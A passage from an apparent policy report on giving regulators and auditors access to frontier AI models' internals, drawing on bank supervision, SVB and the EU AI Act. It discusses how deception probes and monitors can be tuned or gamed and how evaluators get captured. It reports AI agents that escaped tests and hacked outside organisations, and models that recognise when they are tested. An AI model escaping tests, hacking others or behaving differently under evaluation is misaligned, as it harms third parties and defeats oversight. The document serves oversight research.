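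The paper also covers models that change after the FDA has cleared a device. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, one option is to repeat the original tests and compare the results. The agency asks separately about updates by the model's developer, because the device maker may not control when they happen. The FDA could learn from a confidential file that such an update was coming and what had changed, but it would still need access to the model to run a monitor on the new version.

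## How do bank supervisors work inside the firms they oversee?

US regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year, often with desks in the banks' offices. These examiners read internal records, question staff and tell the bank in confidence what it has to fix. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may also have desks in the companies' offices, but they have much weaker rights. Economists have also measured whether bank supervision works, and its worst failures are publicly documented in detail.

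Three federal agencies share most of the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its 12 regional Reserve Banks to supervise some state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

### Why a bank has little reason to refuse

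Federal law lets OCC examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question people under oath (GovInfo). It extends these powers to companies affiliated with the bank (Federal Reserve). If a bank does not act on the OCC's recommendations within 120 days, the agency can publish its findings after giving 90 days' notice. These powers are much wider than those of an FDA inspector, who cannot demand a drug company's financial data.

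The information bank examiners gather and the conclusions they reach are "confidential supervisory information". This belongs to the agency, so a bank may not publish even its own rating without the agency's permission. Under *18 USC 1906* (OpenJurist), an examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers to outsiders commits an offence.

Legal privilege is a harder problem. It normally keeps a company's communications with its lawyers private, but a company that shows them to one outsider can lose this protection against everyone else. Most US courts apply this rule even when the outsider is the government, according to the law firm K&L Gates. A bank that gave examiners its lawyers' advice about a faulty product might then have to hand that advice over to customers suing it.

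Congress therefore made an exception for banks, which can give privileged material to their supervisors and keep the privilege against others, according to Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified*. Lawyers disagree about whether examiners can demand such material. A commentary on the legal website JD Supra says that examiners can interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full, while NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that their powers do not extend that far. The exception is useful in either case because it makes voluntary disclosure safe.

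Together, these rules answer most of the objections that a company could raise:

| Objection | Answer in US bank supervision | Position of an AI developer that hosts evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider has no right to see this | Examiners may look at all the bank's affairs | The developer agrees the scope by contract |
| Rivals could learn our secrets | Federal law restricts what examiners may reveal | Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements |
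| Our customers expect privacy | An examiner who names borrowers commits a crime | Contracts and general privacy law apply |
| People suing us could get the documents | Disclosure to a supervisor does not waive privilege | Disclosure to an evaluator probably does |

The last row could matter a lot after an accident. Companies often ask lawyers to lead internal investigations, partly to keep the results privileged. A developer that let METR read its lawyers' account of what went wrong would risk having to give that account to anyone who sued. A law could remove this risk with almost no harm to the public, since the people suing would be no worse off than if the evaluator had never seen the document.

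### From a private warning to a public order

Examiners used to visit about once a year to check the quality of a bank's loans. Since the 1990s they have focused much more on how a bank manages risk, which they judge from regular meetings and internal reports. They give the bank a confidential rating from 1 (least concern) to 5 (most concern). If they find a problem, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank writes a plan to fix the problem, and the examiners approve it and track its progress.

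If a bank responds too slowly, its supervisor may have it sign a confidential agreement called a memorandum of understanding. After that, the supervisor can issue a public order, fine the bank, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers. An evaluator embedded in an AI company can only complain to the company's board or publish what the contract allows.

Supervisors keep early warnings secret partly because depositors who heard that their bank was in trouble might all try to withdraw their money, which could destroy a bank that could otherwise recover. This reason hardly applies to AI. If an evaluator published evidence that a model sometimes deceives its users, the developer might lose customers, but it would not have to repay most of its funding at once. Some findings about AI should stay secret for a time because they would help attackers, but that justifies far less secrecy than bank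 supervisors maintain.

### An expert whom the firm must pay

UK financial regulators can have a firm inspected without employing all the necessary experts themselves. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can order a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions and either appoints the expert or approves the inspected firm's choice. In both cases, the inspected firm pays and must give the expert reasonable help.

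A regulator whose staff could not fit a probe could use a similar power to order a report from experts who can. The company would pay for the report but could not cancel it if it disliked the early results, so the payment would be less worrying than under an ordinary contract. But the experts might still want more work from the company, and a regulator with no technical staff would struggle to tell a good report from a poor one.

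The regulator may also be unable to publish the report. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority ordered a review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The experts' 2016 report described widespread inappropriate treatment of customers. The regulator published summaries but said it could not release the full text without consent. A parliamentary committee published the full report in February 2018.

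### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

The effects of supervision are hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the largest and riskiest banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. A bank of a given size might be the third largest in one district and the fifteenth largest in another. Records of examiners' hours confirmed that the top-ranked banks in a district get more attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk.

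The researchers then matched top-ranked banks with similar banks elsewhere that ranked lower. On average, the closely supervised banks had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans as a share of their lending. Their earnings were also steadier, especially in downturns. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours reduced earnings volatility by 9% to 10%, which lowered the chance of failure about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

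This is fairly good evidence that regular attention changes behaviour, although the researchers worked for the New York Fed, which is a supervisor. They could not rule out hidden differences between the matched banks, such as the strength of local competition. Two other studies they cite support the result, finding that banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby supervisory office closed. The research does not show which part of supervision helps. Examiners may strengthen the position of a bank's own risk managers, pass on good practice from other banks, or push the bank to collect better data.

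If the first explanation is right, an outside team at an AI company might help simply by asking what the company's safety staff think and expecting an answer. The team would need more freedom to talk to employees than Apollo Research has at OpenAI.

Hirtle and colleagues also cite a study of banks that changed supervisors by switching between national and state charters. The banks typically got a better rating from the new supervisor. Some may have improved, but the pattern suggests that companies benefit from choosing who inspects them.

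### Inspecting a bank's own models

A bank's internal risk model is the closest equivalent in finance to a proprietary AI model that outsiders have to inspect. Since 2007, the Basel II rules have let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. If the standard rules require €8 million of capital for €100 million of loans, a bank whose model halves the weight the rules give those loans needs only €4 million. Supervisors have to approve each model, and many banks have more than 100.

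Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, compared these models' predictions with what happened to German loans. The banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, so for several years two banks could lend to the same company under different rules. Both had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, but only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate.

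For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital. This reduced the capital required by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more, if the rules had used actual default rates. Banks charged higher interest on these loans than on loans still under the old rules, which suggests that they knew how risky these loans were.

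When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their old estimates. The errors were worse for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The estimates were also lower at banks short of capital, and the gap between capital and actual losses was wider where the rules let a bank estimate more of the inputs itself.

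A developer would face a similar temptation if it had to delay a model whenever its own deception probe scored too high. Without falsifying anything, its staff could make many defensible choices about training examples, layers and thresholds, and keep the ones that let the release go ahead. Approving the monitor's design in advance would not be enough to prevent this, because the German supervisors had also approved the banks' models in advance.

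In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB) began a much closer review. Its inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, according to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). They recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them serious, though some came from unclear rules or differing national practices. The ECB let the banks keep using the models, but required changes and often imposed temporary limits. It estimated that the review would raise the banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines their capital requirements, by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount the inspected models covered.

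*Severity over quantity* (Beyer and Kund, 2026) describes how the ECB inspects a bank's risk model. The bank first supplies information for an opening meeting. Experts then study the model on the bank's premises and write a report that rates each deficiency from F1 (low) to F4 (very high). Once the ECB's supervisory board approves the report, the bank has a fixed time to correct the problems. If the model seems to understate risk, the ECB can make the bank multiply its estimates by a set factor until the problems are corrected.

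This kind of temporary correction would be useful for AI. If an evaluator found that a deception probe missed half the known cases, a regulator could require a lower alarm threshold or more human review until the developer improved the probe. The developer could still use the model meanwhile, which would avoid some of the delay that critics of an "FDA for AI" fear.

Beyer and Kund studied 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that led to such limits. The number of deficiencies did not significantly affect how much extra capital the ECB demanded, but the most severe ones did, and they often concerned how the bank handled its data. Inspectors of a probe should probably also start with its data, since mislabelled or unrepresentative examples can make a probe unreliable even if its code is correct.

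More recent figures are encouraging. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compared banks' default estimates for smaller companies with actual defaults, using data that the European Banking Authority collected between 2017 and 2024. On average, the estimates were 1.5 times the actual default rate. This does not prove that the models have become cautious, because the estimates are meant to reflect a long-run average that includes bad years, so they can exceed actual defaults in better years. The overall figure also hides some banks whose estimates were far too low.

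To find those cases, the researchers tested each group of borrowers with the same rating. If a bank estimates a 1% chance of default for each of 1,000 companies, it should expect about 10 defaults. If defaults are independent, there is just under a 5% chance of 16 or more, so 16 defaults would suggest the estimate is too low. By this test, up to 16.7% of the banks' lending to smaller companies had estimates that were too low. But companies tend to fail together in a recession. After allowing for this, Casellina and colleagues put the share at about 3%.

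The supervisors could run this test on numbers that banks already report, without inspecting any model. It works because a borrower eventually either repays or defaults. AI inspectors could rarely check a deception probe against such clear outcomes, because they may never learn whether a suspicious reply was a lie. They would therefore depend more than bank inspectors do on access to the model and on tests with planted faults.

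### Deference at the New York Fed

People who work beside the staff they inspect may come to share the staff's views, which economists call regulatory capture. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study what its supervisors had missed before the financial crisis. Beim (2014) described the project to the Senate.

Some New York Fed staff had offices inside the major banks but lacked the initiative to act on what they saw, according to CU Times (2014). Beim's report found "excessive deference to banks". Examiners thought they needed good relations with bankers to get information, and often believed that avoiding confrontation would help, according to Bloomberg News. Inside the New York Fed, layers of review weakened examiners' findings, and examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, Common Dreams (2014) reports.

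One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360 (2014) reports that senior Fed officers asked Beim to delete the remark and that he refused.

The New York Fed then hired new examiners, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it placed inside Goldman Sachs. It fired her after seven months. She sued, claiming that her bosses had punished her for refusing to withdraw a negative finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied this and said it had fired her for poor performance. A judge dismissed the case without deciding whether her claim was true, according to ProPublica.

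Segarra had secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings. NPR's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency* includes a recording of officials discussing a Goldman transaction that one of them calls "legal but shady". The recordings do not establish why she lost her job, and they cover only one team at one bank. But they fit Beim's description from three years earlier, which suggests the criticism had not changed the culture much.

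Two common remedies are rotation and cooling-off periods. The OCC moves the head of each large-bank team to another post after about five years. Under a 2004 law, a senior examiner who has worked on one bank for at least two of the last 12 months must wait a year before taking a job there. The OCC also planned to move examiners out of the banks' offices, but dropped the plan during President Trump's first term.

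These rules would help at AI companies, because evaluators could easily leave for much better-paid jobs at the companies they evaluate. But few people can do this work, and some would not become evaluators if that meant a year away from the leading developers. Rotation also loses knowledge, because each new team has to learn the company's systems. A rule that let evaluators record disagreements with their own managers would have smaller drawbacks and would more directly address the problem Beim described.

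### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day and asked for another $100 billion. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a critical review of its own work seven weeks after the failure (Federal Reserve, 2023).

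The supervisors had found many of SVB's problems. When it failed, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed had also expanded its team at SVB from about eight people to 20 in 2021. METR, by comparison, has six people inside Anthropic.

The supervisors were slow to act, though. They rated SVB's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeated signs of weak risk control. They noticed problems with the bank's interest-rate risk in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they did. They also spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding but never delivered it.

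The Federal Reserve's full review blames a culture of consensus in which staff kept collecting evidence while the bank's condition worsened. The team that took over in 2021 inherited good ratings and hesitated to reverse them so soon, so the change of staff did not lead to a fresh judgement. Evaluators who take over from another team at an AI company should make their own first assessment before reading that team's conclusions.

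SVB also adjusted its models when they gave unwelcome results. In April 2022 its estimates of interest-rate risk exceeded a limit set by its board. Managers changed the assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits in the bank, which lowered the estimate but not the risk. They also loosened the bank's tests of whether it could survive large withdrawals. A developer that raised a probe's threshold after too many alarms would be doing much the same thing, so evaluators should see every change to a monitor and the reason for it.

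The Fed released more than two dozen confidential documents with its review, including supervisory letters and examination results. These show in detail what examiners knew and when, but depositors and investors could have used the information much earlier. Hirtle and Kovner report in a survey of research on supervision that disclosure informs investors, although its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes. Publishing how many serious findings a company has left open, and for how long, would put some pressure on both the company and its supervisor without revealing many secrets.

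### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The lesson of SVB is still disputed. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review partly blames an earlier policy change that put a greater burden of proof on supervisors and made some of them slower to act. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, thinks the supervisors were "distracted" by less important issues. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that she has asked an outside firm for a new review. Some observers doubt the new review's independence, and Randal Quarles, a former Fed vice chair, has done work for the firm. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* promises a more objective account than the 2023 review.

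Supervision has since changed. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve most formal findings for practices that could do material financial harm. At the end of that month, the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30%.

There is a reasonable case for focusing on the most severe problems. SVB's examiners had dozens of open findings, yet for years they made only informal comments about the interest-rate risk that did so much damage. Beyer and Kund's results also support this focus. But weak management usually shows up before large losses do, so examiners who have to prove material harm may act too late. The American Prospect (2026) argues that Bowman is creating the conditions for another panic.

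A rule like this would be a mistake for AI. Monitors of internal states are most useful as early warnings, before a model has harmed anyone. An evaluator who found signs of deception in 2% of test runs could rarely prove that serious harm would follow, so under a strict version of the rule, the evaluator could not require the developer to act.

The past year also shows how much supervision depends on political support, since one appointment can change a regulator's willingness to use its right of access even if the statute stays the same. According to a Senate Banking Committee release, Democratic senators asked Bowman about reported allegations that she may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained. In July, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked the Fed's inspector general to look into the new SVB review, including whether it wastes public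 money.

### The Comptroller's stolen email

In February 2025 the OCC discovered that intruders had used an administrator's account to get into its staff's email. It told Congress in April that the messages included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. The intruders had reportedly read some 150,000 messages from about 100 officials' accounts since mid-2023. JPMorgan Chase and BNY then reportedly cut back the information they sent to the agency electronically.

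Laws that punish examiners for leaks don't stop hackers, and the banks' response shows that poor security at a regulator can weaken supervision. The banks still had to let examiners in, but they could be slower and more careful about sending material outside the bank. This is a good reason for examiners to read sensitive material on the company's own systems.

An AI regulator's email would be an attractive target for hackers even if the agency never held any weights, because it could contain a monitor's threshold, examples of what the monitor misses, and reports of faults the developer had not yet fixed. The agency should keep such details out of ordinary email and store as few of them as it can.

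### How far the comparison goes

Bank examiners mostly handle records. Someone who stole every loan file at JPMorgan could do a lot of damage but could not use the files to run a copy of the bank, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could run the model. Like drug regulation, bank supervision therefore provides little evidence about whether a public agency could safely hold the weights. It does support letting outsiders examine a model on the developer's premises, as the ECB's inspectors examine risk models at banks.

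In return for supervision, banks also get government deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank. Behn and colleagues explain that this support encourages banks to take more risk, and that capital rules are meant to counteract this. A bank can hardly stay in business after losing its deposit insurance, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. AI developers have no comparable public backing for a regulator to withdraw, so a law would have to rely on fines, limits on sales or access to government contracts.

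The main reason for supervision still applies even without public backing. Hirtle and colleagues point out that a bank's managers do not bear the full cost of its failure, so they accept more risk than the public would want. The same is true of a developer whose model could help with a cyberattack on someone else.

Bank supervision in its present form is also too slow for AI. After the ECB's review of risk models, more than 40% of the required corrections had deadlines of 12 to 18 months, and only a quarter had to be finished within a year. A frontier developer may release several models in that time. With deadlines this long, a developer might not correct a monitor until after it had replaced the model being monitored.

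## Should a public authority hold the access, or license auditors to hold it?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand access to a frontier model's weights, and it can fine a developer that refuses. No American law grants a similar power, and the British and American testing institutes still depend on what developers agree to give them. Governments could also leave most of the testing to private auditors and supervise them, as they do for company accounts.

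### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act assigns this work to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model to investigate large-scale ("systemic") risks, or to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act if the documents it has requested are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

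The Act itself mentions access through software connections or other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific, listing internal access, the weights, the machines that host the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Commission may ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

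The regulation doesn't mention activations, but access to the weights covers them in practice, and permission to modify the system's state seems to include steering. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for this access, which would help an evaluator who has to fit a new probe.

It is less clear whether the Commission could take away a copy of the weights. Access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could reasonably argue that a probe can run on the developer's own machines. The Commission would have a better argument for using machines outside the developer's control if it suspected the developer of supplying the wrong model.

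One unusual clause lets the Commission order a developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This would help an evaluator keep a probe secret from the people training the model, but a developer that ignored the order could still monitor its own machines.

The experts must protect business secrets and maintain adequate security, and the Commission can dismiss them if they do not. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have agreements with developers. Such an agreement does not automatically disqualify them, but the Commission may not consider some of the people best prepared to run a probe on a closed model independent enough.

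A developer that fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the market temporarily if it finds initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission therefore holds four of the five rights that make up access for a monitor: it can design the monitor, run it, read the results and act on them. The fifth is publication, but the regulation has detailed rules on confidentiality and no duty to publish what an evaluation finds.

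### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, which most of the relevant developers have signed. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), does name activations. Appendix 3.4 commits signatories to giving evaluation teams adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. (Logits are the raw scores a model converts into word probabilities.) The teams should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with relevant training data and past test results.

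Appendix 3.5 requires developers to give independent outside evaluators adequate access, information and time "pursuant to Appendix 3.4", so the same list applies to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reads the two appendices this way too. Apollo Research describes the list as applying to in-house evaluators and wants official guidelines on what outsiders should get. The text seems more favourable to outsiders than Apollo suggests, but guidelines would still help because much depends on the words "as appropriate". A developer could claim that prompts are enough for a particular test, and an evaluator who disagreed would have to persuade the AI Office.

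The Code also exempts a developer from using an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The right to outside access is subject to background checks on contractors who could reach the weights of an unreleased model. These checks are reasonable, but a slow one could use up an evaluator's time.

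Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR had ten for Claude Mythos 5.1, and the UK's institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who needed a week to choose a layer and prepare labelled examples would have 15 days left for testing in a 20-day visit and five in a ten-day visit.

Another clause forbids developers to store or analyse an evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. This protects the texts an auditor uses to fit and test a probe, which often reveal more than the probe itself. In an ordinary locked room, the evaluator has to trust the developer to obey this clause, but a secure enclave could enforce it.

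### Has enforcement begun?

The AI Office has started using its powers, but so far it has publicly asked only for information, not for access to a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the office will prefer to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and can use formal powers if these are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their safety duties. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

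Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) summarises the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that the office had asked developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, but did not name the companies.

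The investigation may show how far the Act reaches. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press coverage say this puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers, because the agents escaped from tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers are weakest while a developer is training a model or using it internally, when a probe might be most useful.

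But the exemption may be narrower than this, and a court may have to settle its scope. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, the company's flagship. If a model is already on sale in Europe, its developer can hardly describe a test of it as pre-market work. Developers are also expected under the Act to assess large-scale risks, and the Commission could ask how they reached their conclusions even if it could not regulate every experiment.

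### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside assessors, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not require them to use an outside assessor or to give one any particular access. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

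New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer could comply with both state laws while letting outsiders test its models only by sending prompts. Apollo Research warns that models that recognise when they are being tested could undermine the aims of both laws.

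Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
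- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. But working on site does not guarantee access to activations, as OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research shows. A law meant to allow internal-state monitoring should explicitly authorize it, and the EU's wording about inspecting and modifying the system's state would be a good starting point.

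Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. This would give evaluators a right to be there, rather than an invitation the company can withdraw. The proposal is also some evidence that at least one leading developer thinks it could accept compulsory inspection.

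Governments can also ask for access as customers. The US defence budget law for 2026 requires evaluation standards for buying AI, and Apollo Research suggests writing deeper access into them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for areas such as health and defence. Using purchasing rules this way needs no new regulator, but a developer could avoid the requirement by giving up the contract.

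### What the British and American institutes receive

Britain's AISI and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently called CAISI) test models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic gave one of the more detailed accounts of this testing in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company gave the testers early versions of its safeguards, models with the safeguards switched off, documents on how the safeguards worked, and access to live scores from the classifiers that screen conversations for misuse. The scores helped the testers refine their attacks.

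This is unusually good access for outsiders. It includes the scores of a developer's own monitor, but not activations. Neither institute seems to have published results from white-box methods on a closed frontier model. AISI has relevant experience, because it tested methods that read a model's internal states in its sandbagging game. But researchers had trained the models specifically for that game, so AISI did not need a developer's permission.

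Either institute may have done such work in private. CAISSI's recent work is particularly hard to judge because the institute has stopped publishing its research.

### Why give the access to a public authority?

An authority with legal powers can inspect an unwilling developer. OpenAI and Anthropic invited their evaluators, and both are probably more open than a developer with something to hide. The EU case is a small example of why compulsion is useful. When the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, it could demand more.

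Governments also know things that private auditors do not. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier that distinguishes dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency knew which details would help someone build a weapon. A probe for the same purpose would need labelled examples, and an auditor without security clearance might not be able to write good ones.

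A public authority does not have to please the companies it inspects either. Civil servants with a right of entry would not have to worry, as the Hugging Face researchers did, about future invitations. But bank examiners with such a right have still deferred to the firms they inspected.

### The independence of CAISSI

The obvious risk of a public authority is that politicians control it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. CAISI has no permanent head. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

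Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help run CAISSI.

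Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others said that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. The centre has stopped publishing, which is more worrying than the change in reporting lines because outsiders cannot check findings they never see. Congress started asking why in August, but it is hard to tell whether the White House had anything to do with the halt.

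Political control of a public authority would do more harm if the authority had access to internal states. Anyone can repeat a prompt-based test of a public model, so a false official result would probably be exposed quickly. If CAISI were the only outside body that could run a probe on an unreleased model, nobody beyond the government and the developer could check its account.

A law could reduce this danger by giving the head of the authority a fixed term, making publication automatic, and letting staff record their disagreements. One such safeguard in the EU is its scientific panel, whose experts can issue a formal alert about a model. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, most of them are academics, who serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models,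 and on how easy models are to monitor. But the Commission is also a political body with trade interests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement, which suggests that the groups do not assume it will happen.

### Could a government misuse the access?

A government with a powerful model's weights could use it for surveillance, propaganda or cyberattacks, without the developer's safeguards or knowledge. In a similar case, the US National Security Agency found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and reportedly used it for years without telling Microsoft. Hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. The next month, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

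This is a strong argument against giving a government its own copy of the weights, but a weaker one against letting officials run approved monitors on the developer's machines, where they could not use the model freely or take it away. Even then, an official could misuse a probe. For example, a classifier built to test whether a model panders to users' politics could also identify users by their politics. The law should therefore limit evaluators to stated purposes and, in most evaluations, to test prompts that contain no customer data.

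The EU's logging clause creates a difficulty because a log of everything the evaluators ran would make misuse much easier to discover but would also reveal their probe to the developer. An independent body, such as a court or a data protection authority, could keep an encrypted log and open it only if someone made a credible complaint.

### Too few staff

Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. Stan reports that the unit with the new evaluation powers has 36 people. The Federal Reserve had 20 people supervising Silicon Valley Bank alone.

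As a rough estimate, suppose the AI Office covered eight developers that each made five substantial updates a year, and four people each spent 20 working days checking a probe after every update. Monitoring would then take 8 × 5 × 4 × 20 = 3,200 working days a year. At 220 working days per person, that is 14 to 15 full-time staff, or about 40% of the unit. The unit could probably manage this only by neglecting other duties, such as reviewing documents and investigating accidents.

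CAISSI is in a worse position, with a budget that the Associated Press puts at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Anthropic's planned investment in its agreement with Accenture comes to at least $200 million a year, 20 times CAISSI's budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

More money would help, but governments rarely match the salaries at AI companies. They can employ a small expert team and hire outside specialists for particular jobs, as the EU's rules allow. The team still needs enough expertise to recognise a badly fitted probe.

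### Developers in other countries

Most of the leading developers are American, so a European authority may need information and access from companies with no important facilities in Europe. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports a three-month delay, which is long enough for a frontier developer to release a new model.

The delay happened when the EU depended mostly on goodwill. Now it can fine a foreign developer based on its worldwide turnover, or order it to withdraw a model from the European market. These threats are serious for a company with many European customers, but they do little against a developer that does not sell in Europe. A company might also respond by releasing its models there later or not at all. The US government might object if the EU demanded the weights of an American model that can help with cyberattacks.

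Authorities could avoid some of these conflicts by sharing the work. AISI could run a monitor at a developer's London office, for example, and send the results to Brussels under an agreed standard. Each government would have to trust another government's evaluators, but fewer people would need access to the model. The problem hardly arises with open-weight models.

### Licensed auditors under a public overseer

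Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, both companies and nonprofits, do most of this work. Their main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created the board in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from the company in one year, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

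The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation under the control of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial markets regulator. It registers audit firms, sets standards that the SEC must approve, and inspects samples of the firms' work. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. An equivalent overseer for AI could rerun only a sample of an auditor's cases, using the same probe on the same texts, to check whether the auditor had reported the results correctly.

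Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities. The overseer could base part of it on a practical examination in which candidates investigate models with planted faults. *AuditBench* already provides 56 such models, though an official examination would need secret ones. An auditor that could not find a planted deception, or that reported many deceptions that were not there, should not get access to a real frontier model.

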